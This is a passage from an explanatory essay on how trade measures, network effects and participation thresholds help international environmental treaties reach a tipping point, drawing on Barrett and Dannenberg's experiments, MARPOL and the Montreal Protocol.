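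Retaliation can also change the kind of game. If a were 2 instead of 1.5, and outsiders did not retaliate, even the first state would gain by joining, because it could collect tariffs from four partners. Every state would join, and coordination would be easy. With other payoffs, the game without retaliation can be a prisoners' dilemma, a chicken game or a coordination game. With retaliation, only the prisoners' dilemma and the coordination game are possible. A chicken game, in which some states would have joined, becomes a prisoners' dilemma, in which none do.

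The remaining coordination game is risky. If a state has no idea what the other four will do and thinks each is equally likely to join or stay out, it expects two to join on average. Whether it joins or not, it then expects free trade with two states and a trade war with the other two. Trade gives it no reason to prefer either choice, but it can gain 3 points by free riding. In this section's first table of five-state payoffs, staying out is worth 15 points against 12 for joining when b is 3, and 11 against 8 when b is 1.

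Game theorists call an outcome risk-dominant if it is the stable outcome that players choose under this kind of uncertainty. With retaliation, the risk-dominant outcome is always that nobody joins, even though every state would be better off if all joined. Joining is worth the risk only if a state thinks each of the others is more than 62.5 per cent likely to join when b is 3, or more than 87.5 per cent likely when b is 1. A participation threshold helps because a state can ratify without starting a trade war that too few other states will support.

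### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known proposal of this kind is William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), which he presented to the American Economic Association as its president. Under the proposal, a group of countries would adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on imports from every country outside the group. According to the article's abstract, quoted in Legal Planet's *Should the WTO Run International Climate Policy* (2015), the only stable groups without sanctions are those that cut emissions very little.

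Nordhaus tested target carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne of carbon dioxide, and tariffs of up to 10 per cent, in an empirical model of the world economy. With some combinations of carbon price and tariff, every country joins the club, so the club never has to impose its tariffs. With others, only some or none join. As Barrett and Dannenberg point out, a computer algorithm selects the outcome, so the results do not show whether full membership was the only stable outcome or one of two. If there were two, real countries could end up in the worse one.

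Barrett and Dannenberg object mainly to Nordhaus's assumption that countries will not retaliate. In his model, all countries agree before the game begins not to respond to the club's tariffs, which means approving in advance a punishment that could later fall on them. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this promise is not credible, because a country refrains from imposing tariffs only when it expects its partners to do the same. They too assume that states keep some promises, but only those made by joining a treaty that is in force, which international law requires them to carry out.

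Retaliation may be less certain than in their model, where an outsider always gains by retaliating. A small country may not gain if its tariffs mainly raise prices for its own consumers, while a large economy can hurt the club far more. For many groups of countries, the tipping point therefore probably lies between the two extremes in the table above and depends heavily on whether the large economies have joined.

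### Would states carry out the threat?

A trade war hurts both sides, and how the damage is divided depends on the number of parties. When b is 3, two states that stop trading freely with each other lose 3 points each.

| Number of parties | Trade loss to each party | Trade loss to each non-party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |

When only one or two states have joined, restricting trade with outsiders hurts each party more than it hurts each outsider. Once four have joined, the one remaining outsider loses four times as much as each party. If the states were unequal, market size would also matter, and three large importers could threaten outsiders more than ten small ones.

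The model leaves out some of the difficulty by assuming that a tariff always benefits the state that imposes it in the short run. In practice, governments may be reluctant to cut off a valuable trading partner over an issue such as climate change. Barrett warned in 2008 that punishments have to be severe to change a country's mind, but usually become less credible as they become more severe. Raising b from 3 to 6 would lower the tipping point from 2.5 to 2.25, but each of three parties facing two outsiders would lose 12 points instead of 6.

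A dispute over steel between the United States and the European Union shows how a threat of trade retaliation can be credible. The United States imposed tariffs on steel imports in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. WTO rules allowed the European Union to respond with its own tariffs. It chose politically sensitive products, including citrus fruit from Florida, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida could again be important. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. The European Union had been hurt directly, it could aim its response at one country, and that country had already accepted the rules allowing the response. Any or all of these conditions may be absent when a group of states punishes a free rider.

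The last of those differences is legitimacy. Barrett asks who should decide what a country ought to do about climate change, and who should choose its punishment if it refuses. Countries that consider a treaty unfair may see its trade measures as bullying and retaliate even when doing so harms them too. When Britain arranged a debate on climate change in the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry because they wanted the subject to stay in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. The debate ended without a resolution or even a statement.

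Whether countries act alone or together also matters legally. Lay (2008) argues that trade measures by a single country are more open to challenge under WTO rules, and that restrictions can draw in reluctant states once enough others take part. Barrett and Dannenberg call the WTO's position ambiguous, but think its past rulings suggest it would view a joint effort more favourably. A participation threshold could help by preventing a handful of states from imposing tariffs in the name of a treaty that most of the world had rejected.

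In the game described so far, every state that joins also contributes, but in practice a state might ratify a treaty to escape the tariffs and then do nothing. To prevent this, members would have to apply the trade measures to parties that break their obligations as well as to non-parties. Barrett expects that negotiators would then try to weaken the obligations so that nobody risks being punished. As a result, every state could join the treaty and it could still achieve little.

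Trade measures may also harm trade itself. Limão's *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (2002) studies agreements in which a government that breaks its promises on one issue can face punishment on both. If the government values the two issues independently, linking them increases cooperation on one and reduces it on the other. Barrett and Dannenberg's model shows no such loss when coordination succeeds, because trade then stays entirely free. Limão's result is a reason to doubt that real linkage would leave trade unharmed.

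### Measures that protect the members too

Trade measures are more credible when members gain from using them. One such gain is preventing leakage, the movement of a restricted activity from parties to non-parties. For example, if a treaty makes steel more expensive to produce in member countries, some production and its emissions may move elsewhere.

Members can correct for leakage with a border adjustment, which taxes imports according to the emissions from their production and gives exporters a matching rebate. This stops foreign producers from gaining an unfair advantage, but their governments can still free ride on the members' cuts. The adjustment is also difficult to calculate, because two identical products from the same country may have caused very different emissions, depending on how the factories got their electricity. A tariff or ban meant to make countries join can be much cruder,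 because the members hope never to use it.

Barrett therefore favours separate agreements for individual industries. Members of an agreement on a heavily traded industry would want to keep out cheaper products from non-members anyway, so their threat to do so is credible. Richer members would help poorer ones pay for the changes, to make the agreement fairer.

Aluminium is Barrett's main example. In 2008, twelve countries accounted for 82 per cent of production and ten companies for more than half. Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz (2024), in *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, suggest a treaty whose parties would replace the carbon anodes in their smelters with inert ones and import aluminium only from each other. They contrast this with the European Union's policy of applying its own climate rules to foreign producers, which they think may invite retaliation. Aluminium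 production causes about 2 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so the treaty would address only a small part of the problem.

### Oil tankers and technical standards

States can also reach a tipping point without tariffs if a technology has network effects, meaning that it becomes more useful or cheaper as others adopt it. Barrett's example is the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL.

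Until the 1950s, tankers that had delivered their oil filled some of their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and washed out others. The water mixed with oil left in the tanks, and captains emptied it into the sea. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the loss at about 400 tons of oil on an average voyage and at least a million tons a year for all tankers together, twice as much as accidents spilled.

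MARPOL restricts how much oil a tanker may release, which is hard to check at sea, and requires equipment that makes these discharges unnecessary. Tankers either keep separate tanks for seawater or wash their cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water, and large tankers built after 1982 must be able to do both. Inspectors can check the equipment in any port and detain a ship that lacks it.

Most shipping states objected. Separate tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no financial benefit to the owner. But a tanker is only useful if it can enter ports. *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) explains that the equipment becomes more valuable to owners as more ports comply with the treaty. Past a critical number of participating countries, this favours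 wider membership. Turning away polluting tankers also protects coastal states' own beaches, so there is less doubt that they will do it.

Barrett and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of oil now travels in ships that meet MARPOL's specifications. Network effects may not explain all of this. According to Mitchell, states accepted the equipment rules largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Pressure from one powerful country therefore helped get the standard adopted. The requirements also depended on when a ship was built, so the share of compliant tankers would have grown as old ships went out of service.

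Barrett made the general argument with a 2006 model, which Narita and Wagner describe. Countries can keep an old technology or switch to a clean one that costs less as more countries use it. Suppose there are five countries. Switching gives a country 6 points of benefit from its own cleaner technology, and the old technology gives it 1 point after costs. A country gets the same benefits from other countries' choices whether or not it switches, so we can leave those benefits out.

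| Number of other countries that switch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Payoff from switching | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Payoff from the old technology | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tipping point is 2.5, the same as in the trade example with b at 3. A treaty that requires its parties to switch only after three countries have ratified would again protect the early ratifiers and lead the rest to join.

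Network effects can bring the tipping point below half of the other countries, whereas with tariffs it always stays above half if outsiders retaliate. For example, if switching were worth 8 points instead of 6, the tipping point would fall to 1.5. A country that thought the others equally likely to switch or not would then switch. Barrett (2022), in *Getting to Zero*, likewise finds that switching can be the risk-dominant outcome when the tipping point is low enough.

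The method works only where network effects are strong. If the cost of switching in the example fell from 10 to 6 instead of to 2, a country would gain nothing by switching even after all the others had, and each would keep the old technology. Barrett suggests that research could make the clean technology cheaper, which could lower the tipping point or create one where none existed. Candidates include ammonia as a fuel for ships and synthetic fuel for aircraft. But the research may cost more than any single country would gain from it, even if all countries together would gain. In that case, they would first need to agree on how to pay for it.

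## How expectations decide the outcome, and what experiments found

Trade measures and network effects can each give a treaty two stable outcomes, one in which every state joins and one in which none does. The payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs, because each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

### Beliefs that come true

In the original coordination game, if each of the five states expects the other four to join, it joins too, because joining earns it 10 points instead of 5. If each expects the others to stay out, it stays out too, because joining alone would earn it only 2 points. In both cases the expectation proves correct. No state in the second case is making a mistake, given what it believes. Even a government that thinks the treaty is excellent will stay out if it doubts that the others will join.

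A state does better on average by joining if it thinks each of the others is more than 37.5 per cent likely to join. If members had to give up 2 more points, this threshold would rise to 62.5 per cent, and much milder doubts could make the treaty fail.

With a participation threshold, a state loses nothing by ratifying if too few others follow, because the treaty doesn't take effect. But a state that is sure too few will follow also expects to gain nothing by ratifying, so it is still possible that nobody ratifies.

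A public count of ratifications shows states how many others have joined, so they rely less on guesses. Suppose five states decide one at a time. Once two have joined, each of the other three gains by joining, whatever the rest do. The second state can foresee this, so it follows the first, and the first can foresee that as well. In theory, all five join, but the early states have to trust the later ones to reason the same way. A public count can also discourage states from joining. If it stays at one for several years, other governments may conclude that the treaty has little support, because they can't easily tell a slow parliament from a reluctant government.

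### Frontrunners and followers

Coordination is harder when some countries have to act years before others can. Narita and Wagner study this problem for clean technologies that become cheaper as more countries use them. In the earlier example, each of five countries gets 1 point a year from the old technology. A country that switches gets −4 points if no other country has switched. Its payoff rises by 2 points for each other country that has switched, reaching 4 points if all five switch.

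Now suppose that two of the countries, the frontrunners, can switch this year, the other three, the followers, can switch only next year, and nobody can switch back. If both frontrunners switch, each gets −2 points in the first year. In every later year, each gets 4 points if the followers switch too and −2 if the followers do not. The frontrunners' decision therefore depends on what they expect the followers to do.

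The followers also have a coordination problem. If two frontrunners have committed, a follower that switches alone gets 0 points, which is less than it gets from the old technology, but all three followers get 4 each if they switch together. If the frontrunners never start, three followers switching together would still get 0 each. So pessimism among the frontrunners can stop the technology from spreading even when the followers would have been willing to switch, and the followers can do little about it.

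Narita and Wagner also analyse a longer game in which countries can switch in either direction at any time, at a cost that rises with the number switching at once. Sometimes the number of countries already using the technology settles the outcome. Above the tipping point every country eventually switches, and below it every country goes back. But sometimes both paths are open from the same starting point, and expectations decide between them. This can happen only if

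δ² < 4c/F

where δ is the rate at which countries discount the future, c is the amount by which the technology's running cost falls as its use spreads from no countries to all of them, and F measures the cost of switching. Expectations thus matter most when countries are patient and can switch cheaply, because what others do later then weighs more than today's costs.

One of their suggestions follows from this condition. A treaty could favour a technology that is expensive to switch to or abandon, since this locks in the frontrunners and leaves the followers with less to guess about. But the predictable outcome can be a bad one, because everyone abandons the technology if too few countries have adopted it at the start.

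Narita and Wagner also suggest using long-term targets to align expectations. The Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming below 2°C does not oblige any country to cut its emissions now, but it may persuade governments that others will eventually adopt clean technologies. This is an interpretation of their model, and they do not test it. The world badly missed the 1988 Toronto target, which shows that announcing a goal is not enough to make governments believe in it. The model also leaves out trade sanctions, though Narita and Wagner argue that the same reasoning applies whenever joining becomes more attractive as others join.

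### Groups that kept choosing the prisoners' dilemma

If negotiators can choose which game states will play, they first have to see why a coordination game is worth choosing. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether people see this. Students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of five. Before each of four phases, the group chose by majority vote between a prisoners' dilemma and a coordination game, which the paper calls a tipping game. Everyone could see how each member had voted. The group then played the chosen game for five rounds, and in each round every player decided whether to contribute to a public good.

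The dilemma had the same payoffs as the original five-state example. For 20 groups, the alternative was the coordination game described above, in which full cooperation gave each player 10 points, as in the dilemma. For another 20 groups, contributing in this tipping game reduced a player's payoff by 2 more points, so full cooperation gave each player 8.

| Number of other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
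|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Dilemma: do not contribute | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Costlier tipping game: contribute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Costlier tipping game: do not contribute | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Extra cost is a drawback of some treaties. MARPOL's equipment standards gave states a reason to join, but the standards cost more than letting each shipowner find the cheapest way to release less oil.

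When the tipping game offered 10 points, 11 of the 20 groups chose that game at the first vote and the other nine at the second. No group went back to the dilemma, and almost every player contributed from then on. When the tipping game offered 8 points, all 20 groups began with the dilemma, and most were slow to leave it.

| Phase | Groups playing the dilemma | Their average payoff | Groups playing the costlier tipping game | Their average payoff |
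|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7.0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 18 | 6.2 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 6.3 | 4 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 11 | 5.5 | 9 | 7.5 |

Every group that chose the tipping game had reached full contributions by the end of the phase, but ten of the 20 groups never tried it.

The dilemma looks better on paper than the alternative game, because full cooperation pays more and both the highest and the lowest possible payoffs are higher. But cooperation in the dilemma didn't last. In the first round 62 per cent of players contributed, and in the twentieth 5 per cent did. Groups had to experience this decline before they would consider the alternative, and those that cooperated relatively well were more likely to stay in the dilemma, even though they would probably have earned more by switching.

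Besides being disappointed, players had to believe that the tipping game would go better. In a questionnaire afterwards, players were asked whether they had expected the others to contribute in that game. In groups that had tried it, 84 per cent answered "very much", compared with only 38 per cent in groups that had never tried it. Experience during the game must have influenced these answers. Still, many players seem to have blamed the people in their group rather than the rules. Of those who had played only the dilemma, 82 per cent would recommend it to a new group, and one wished the newcomers "a more cooperative group than the one I had".

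Barrett and Dannenberg then made another 20 groups play each game for one phase before they could vote. Five groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game and never chose it afterwards, although on average only 8 per cent of their players contributed in the dilemma. The other 15 groups all chose the tipping game at least once. Because of their low expectations, the players in the five unsuccessful groups never found out whether a second attempt would work.

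No group that had voted for the tipping game failed in this way, probably because the votes were public. Someone who votes for the tipping game presumably intends to contribute, so if three players vote for it, a player who voted against it can expect at least 6 points from contributing and only 5 from not contributing. These public votes are the experiment's closest parallel to a public count of ratifications, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, because people may also cooperate more under rules they have chosen themselves. Some players also did not act on the information the votes gave them. When a group first switched to the tipping game, those who had voted against it were less likely to contribute in the opening round.

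Barrett and Dannenberg can't be certain that the ten groups that never switched to the tipping game would have done better in it, because those groups had different members and might have failed to coordinate. But among players who voted for the dilemma both before and after their group switched, 75 per cent earned more once the majority had overruled them. The published version, *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2017), also concludes that groups that eventually switch do better than those that stay in the dilemma.

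Governments have been similarly reluctant. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, negotiators spent more than fifty years trying to directly limit oil discharges from ships before they turned to equipment standards in the 1970s.

### One vote or a participation threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg tested their model of trade measures in a second experiment. Four hundred students at two German universities took part in its main versions, again in groups of five. Gains from trade were high in half the groups and low in the other half, with the same payoffs as in the earlier examples where b was 3 or 1. Each group first played five rounds of the dilemma with free trade guaranteed. It then voted four times on whether to link trade to the public good, and played five rounds after each vote.

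In half the groups, a single vote for linkage made all five players play the linked game, but each could still choose whether to contribute. This represents countries linking the issues on their own. The other groups had a participation threshold of three votes for linkage if trade gains were high and four if they were low. Everyone who voted for linkage had to contribute for the next five rounds, while players who voted against it could still choose whether to contribute.

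| Trade gains | Votes needed to link | Groups linking after the first vote | Groups linking after the last vote | Average payoff over the four voting phases | Payoff if everyone contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20.3 | 22 |
| High | 3, binding | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 21.0 | 22 |
| Low | 1 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 11.4 | 14 |
| Low | 4, binding | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 12.4 | 14 |

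When one vote was enough, groups tried linkage sooner but often failed to coordinate. With high trade gains, 19 groups tried it and 15 of them coordinated. With low trade gains, all 20 tried it, but fewer than half coordinated. The threshold delayed linkage, but nearly all the groups that reached the threshold coordinated well. Nineteen groups reached it with high gains and 15 with low gains.

The threshold raised average earnings significantly only when trade gains were low. When trade gains were high, groups with a threshold lost about as much by waiting as groups without one lost through failed attempts. But at both levels of trade gains, the lowest-earning quarter of groups earned significantly more with a threshold than without one.

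Groups that linked the issues but failed to coordinate rarely recovered. In 15 of 18 such cases, the group failed again or gave up on linkage. Groups that only fell short of the threshold often reached it at a later vote. This is a reason to prefer a treaty that takes effect only after enough countries ratify it over one that takes effect early and disappoints its members.

In theory, nobody should have hesitated to vote for linkage under the threshold rule, for the same reason that early ratification is safe. But players may have assumed that the others would behave the same way in the linked and unlinked games. With high trade gains, a player who expects two of the other four to contribute would expect 21 points from free riding in the unlinked game and only 12 from contributing in the linked one. The questionnaire answers fit this explanation, since players under the threshold rule who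 never played the linked game expected about the same behaviour from the others in both games.

The threshold rule combined a minimum number of votes with a commitment by those who voted for linkage. To separate the effects of the two, Barrett and Dannenberg tested another version of the rule that required the same number of votes but left everyone free to contribute or not. This version did no better than letting a single player impose linkage. In the published version of the paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude that the threshold works only if a majority agrees and is committed.

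That result qualifies the Magdeburg experiment, where public votes were enough without any commitment. It also suggests that governments should give less weight to the number of signatures, which do not commit states to a treaty's terms, than to the number of ratifications. A government deciding whether to join the High Seas Treaty would have learned more from the number of parties than from the much larger number of signatories.

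### When nobody knows where the threshold is

A treaty states its participation threshold, so everyone can see it. Nature may have thresholds too, such as a level of warming beyond which damage suddenly becomes much worse, but nobody knows exactly where they lie. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports an experiment on this difference. When players knew how much they had to contribute to avert a disaster, the danger turned the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, and groups usually contributed enough. When they knew only a range within which the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how severe the disaster would be made little difference.

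A version of the five-state example shows why. Suppose each state has 5 points that it can keep or spend on prevention, and another 10 that it will lose in a disaster. If everyone knows that prevention takes all five contributions, a state whose four partners contribute does better by contributing too, because it ends up with 10 points instead of 5.

Now suppose that prevention is equally likely to take one, two, three, four or five contributions. Each contribution then lowers the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth 2 points to every state, but the contributor gives up 5 points. These are the same payoffs as in the original prisoners' dilemma, so each state does better by refusing to contribute.

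A shared danger may therefore fail to keep states in a treaty if they don't know how much effort would avert it. Writing an exact participation threshold into the treaty does not remove this uncertainty. A trade measure may help, because the penalty for staying out depends on how many states have joined, which everyone can observe.

### What groups of students can show about states

Most of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums. In the linkage experiment with low trade gains, the difference between full cooperation and no cooperation was 5 points a round, worth 20 euro cents. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies of climate cooperation and found that 92 had used only students. In most of the games, players began with no existing cooperation, and only 17 studies let players communicate.

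Experiments like these are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting what governments will do. Barrett and Dannenberg could change the voting rule while keeping the payoffs the same, which is impossible with real treaties. They also found that people can overlook the advantage of a coordination game even with the payoffs printed in front of them. Governments have more time and expert advice, but they have to estimate the payoffs and may disagree about them.

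The share of groups that succeeded is a much weaker guide to how often states would. Coordination may have been harder for the students because they were anonymous and could communicate only through their votes and choices, while diplomats know one another and can negotiate for years. Narita and Wagner cite an experiment with pairs of players in which talking greatly improved coordination, even without binding promises. On the other hand, a student's decision takes effect at once, while a diplomat's signature may count for little if the government loses the next election.

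Barrett and Dannenberg also used equal players in their experiments, and they acknowledge that differences between countries would change the gains from cooperating and the tipping point. In *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, Casari and Tavoni (2024) tested a version of Nordhaus's climate club with unequal players. They recruited 315 students at the University of Bologna and put them in groups of three, each with a small, a medium and a large player. Club members contributed only if at least one other player joined, and they had to fine anyone who did not contribute. Members lost 1 point for each fine they imposed, and the players they fined could retaliate. The club increased cooperation compared with a game that had neither a club nor fines, but it did not increase the players' total earnings, probably because punishment and retaliation used up the gains.

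The size of the fines made the large player hard to deter. It saved 4 points by not contributing and lost 4 if both other players fined it. The small player saved 8 points by not contributing but faced fines of 16. The large player could also spend 1 point per target to retaliate, taking 8 points from the small player and 5 from the medium one. Casari and Tavoni made the fines unequal because trade sanctions also hurt small countries more than large ones.

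## The Montreal Protocol, a threshold backed by a trade ban

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once widely used in refrigerators and air conditioners, destroy ozone. Each country's emissions thin the layer for everyone, so each state could hope to free ride on the others' cuts. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the convention mainly committed them to research and left restrictions on particular substances to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and 197 states and the European Union now belong to it.

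The original text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covered five CFCs and three halons, which are gases used mainly to put out fires. Parties had to hold their consumption and production of CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut them by 20 per cent from July 1993, and cut them by half from July 1998. They only had to freeze their consumption and production of halons.

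Parties could tighten these limits by a two-thirds vote if the majority accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption. The new limits then bound every party without further ratification. A state that joined therefore accepted duties that could grow, but it also got a vote on them. According to Barrett, the parties had adjusted and amended the treaty seven times by 1998.

### Eleven ratifications and two thirds of consumption

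Under Article 16, the Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states had ratified it, together accounting for at least two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. The Vienna Convention also had to be in force. If these conditions were met later, the Protocol would enter into force ninety days afterward.

If the treaty had required only eleven ratifications, eleven small countries could have brought it into force while the large consumers carried on. The two-thirds share protected early ratifiers from that. It also gave the trade ban its strength, because a CFC producer outside the treaty would lose access to most of the existing market as soon as the ban began. But the share was based on 1986 figures, so it gave little weight to developing countries that planned to use much more later.

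Mexico ratified first, on 31 March 1988, and the United States followed three weeks later, according to the deposit dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. Luxembourg and Portugal brought the number of ratifications to twelve on 17 October. On 16 December, the European Community and seven of its members deposited their ratifications together. By the end of the year, 29 states and the Community had ratified, and the Protocol took effect on the earliest date Article 16 allowed.

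### A trade ban in stages

Article 4 restricted trade with non-parties step by step.

| Date in the 1987 text | Rule on trade with non-parties |
|---|---|
| By 1 January 1990 | Parties ban imports of CFCs and halons |
| By 1 January 1992 | Parties draw up a list of products containing these substances, and ban imports of them within a year of the list taking effect |
| From 1 January 1993 | Developing countries that are parties may not export CFCs or halons |
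| By 1 January 1994 | Parties decide whether they can also ban products made with these substances but not containing them |

Parties also had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-parties and stop giving new subsidies for them. They never adopted the ban on products made with CFCs, because experts found that it was not feasible. For example, the ban would have covered electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent, but customs officers could not have found any trace of the solvent in them.

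These rules made staying out less attractive to an undecided state, and each state that joined made it less attractive still. A non-party that made CFCs lost foreign customers for them and could later lose customers for its refrigerators too. A non-party that imported CFCs would have fewer and fewer places to buy them.

A non-party could escape the import bans if a meeting of the parties found that it complied fully with the treaty's limits and had submitted data to prove it. The penalty therefore fell on states that kept using CFCs freely, rather than on every state that refused to join. This partly answers the complaint that trade measures are a form of bullying, although the parties still decided who had complied.

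Retaliation was also less of a danger than with general tariffs, because a non-party that refused to sell CFCs to parties would only be withholding something they had already agreed to stop buying from it. But nothing in the treaty prevented a non-party from retaliating against unrelated goods.

### Limits on consumption as well as production

The Protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. If the treaty had limited only production, factories could have moved to non-parties and sold their CFCs back to customers in member countries. A limit on consumption closes off that market. Barrett argues that this reduces leakage and so encourages states to join.

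The 1987 text did not forbid rich countries to export to non-parties, but it discouraged them from doing so. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract those exports when calculating its consumption. Suppose that in 1986 a rich country made 130 tonnes of CFCs, exported 30 and consumed 100. After the 20 per cent cut, it may produce 104 tonnes and consume 80. If it sells the other 24 tonnes to parties, it meets both limits. If it sells them to non-parties, its consumption counts as 104 tonnes. To comply, it must supply its own customers with one tonne less for every tonne it sells to non-parties.

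### Delay and money for poorer states

Article 5 let developing countries delay the cuts by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year and stayed below that level during the delay. In those years, a poor country could join at little cost and keep its access to trade. But Article 17 required a richer country that joined late to meet immediately all the limits that already applied to the original parties.

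*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, describes the ten-year delay as a cause of instability. A state that joined because membership required little of it might prefer to leave once the delay ends and it has to make the cuts. The drafters partly guarded against this. A developing country could withdraw only after it had been bound by the cuts for four years, and it had to give a further year's notice. No state has withdrawn from the Protocol, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

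In 1987 the parties promised poorer members only that they would "facilitate" aid and access to technology. Three years later, in London, they agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which essentially pays developing countries what it costs them to comply. Rich countries contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, and by July 2007 they had paid in $2.27 billion. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries could have bargained for more, given how much the others needed them.

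The five-state example shows how a ban and a payment work together. Suppose the ban lowers an outsider's payoff by 2 points for each party and doesn't affect the parties' own payoffs, and the other parties pay a poorer state 2 points if it joins.

| Number of other states that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out, no ban | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Stay out, with the ban | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
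| Join, no payment | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Join, with the payment | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

With the payment alone, the poorer state still does better by staying out, whatever the others do. The ban alone turns the game into the coordination game described earlier, with a tipping point between one and two other members. With both measures, the state gains by joining once one other state has joined. A payment of more than 3 points would also be enough without a ban, but the richer members would have to fund it for every poorer state. The ten-year delay resembles a payment because it lets a state temporarily keep most of what it would have saved by staying out.

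### How membership grew

The Dutch Treaty Database gives the date each party joined. The table counts today's parties, including the European Union, and leaves out states that have since dissolved.

| Year | Joined during the year | Total at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | 30 |
| 1989 | 22 | 52 |
| 1990 | 13 | 65 |
| 1991 | 8 | 73 |
| 1992 | 23 | 96 |
| 1993 | 34 | 130 |
| 1994 | 15 | 145 |
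| 1995 | 5 | 150 |
| 1996 | 10 | 160 |

The number of parties reached 196 in 2009 and 198 in 2019. Growth slowed for three years after the treaty took effect and then picked up sharply. In 1992 and 1993, 57 parties joined, or 52 without the five new states, such as Croatia and Slovakia, that took over the membership of the countries they had belonged to.

A late surge is consistent with the treaty having passed a tipping point, but other things changed at the same time. The London Amendment, which included the Fund, entered into force on 10 August 1992, according to a United Nations handbook, and the stricter export rules began less than five months later. The annual totals can't show how much each contributed.

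India's decision seems to have depended on both. It planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first refused to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that it changed its mind in 1992, when it saw its potential export market shrinking and other countries had promised to help pay for the phase-out. China had joined a year earlier.

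### A ban that members wanted anyway

Barrett regards the trade ban as the main reason states joined and complied. He argues that the threat was credible because the ban, like the limits on consumption, prevented leakage. If members had kept buying CFCs from non-parties, their own factories would have closed without any benefit.

Barrett also writes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which required parties to ban CFC imports from all non-parties by January 1990, when about three quarters of today's parties had not yet joined. The claim makes more sense if it means that few countries lost much trade before they joined. Even then, some of the states that joined after January 1990 may have been responding to a real loss of trade rather than to a threat.

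A comparison of six treaties supports the view that trade mattered. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of statistical research on why states ratify environmental agreements, describes a study by Neumayer of 175 countries that tested whether those that trade more are more likely to ratify. The level of trade made a difference for only three of the treaties, all of which restrict trade: the Montreal Protocol, the convention on trade in endangered species and the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals. It made no significant difference for the Kyoto Protocol or for two treaties on biodiversity and biosafety. If trading nations were simply more inclined to join treaties, the effect should have appeared in all six. However, six treaties are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

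Bellelli and colleagues cite two studies, covering many more agreements, in which states were more likely to ratify a treaty that offered financial or technical help. They also cite Leinaweaver's analysis of 55 agreements, in which treaties with a participation threshold attracted more ratifications. The threshold may be the cause, but negotiators may also be more inclined to include one when they already expect many states to join.

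### Did one ratification speed up others?

The most direct test of tipping is whether states became more willing to join as others joined. This is hard to measure because states may ratify at around the same time without influencing one another, for example in response to the same news about the ozone layer.

*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) models a treaty as a game in which governments decide in every period whether to join, while the net benefit of membership grows over time. Each ratification makes the remaining states wait longer if free riding dominates, but join sooner if the treaty works like a coordination game. The dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol can therefore show which effect was stronger.

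Wagner uses survival analysis, a method medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, to estimate how long a country stays outside the treaty. One factor that may shorten that time is the number of other countries that have already ratified, with more weight given to those with close ties to the country, such as its main trading partners.

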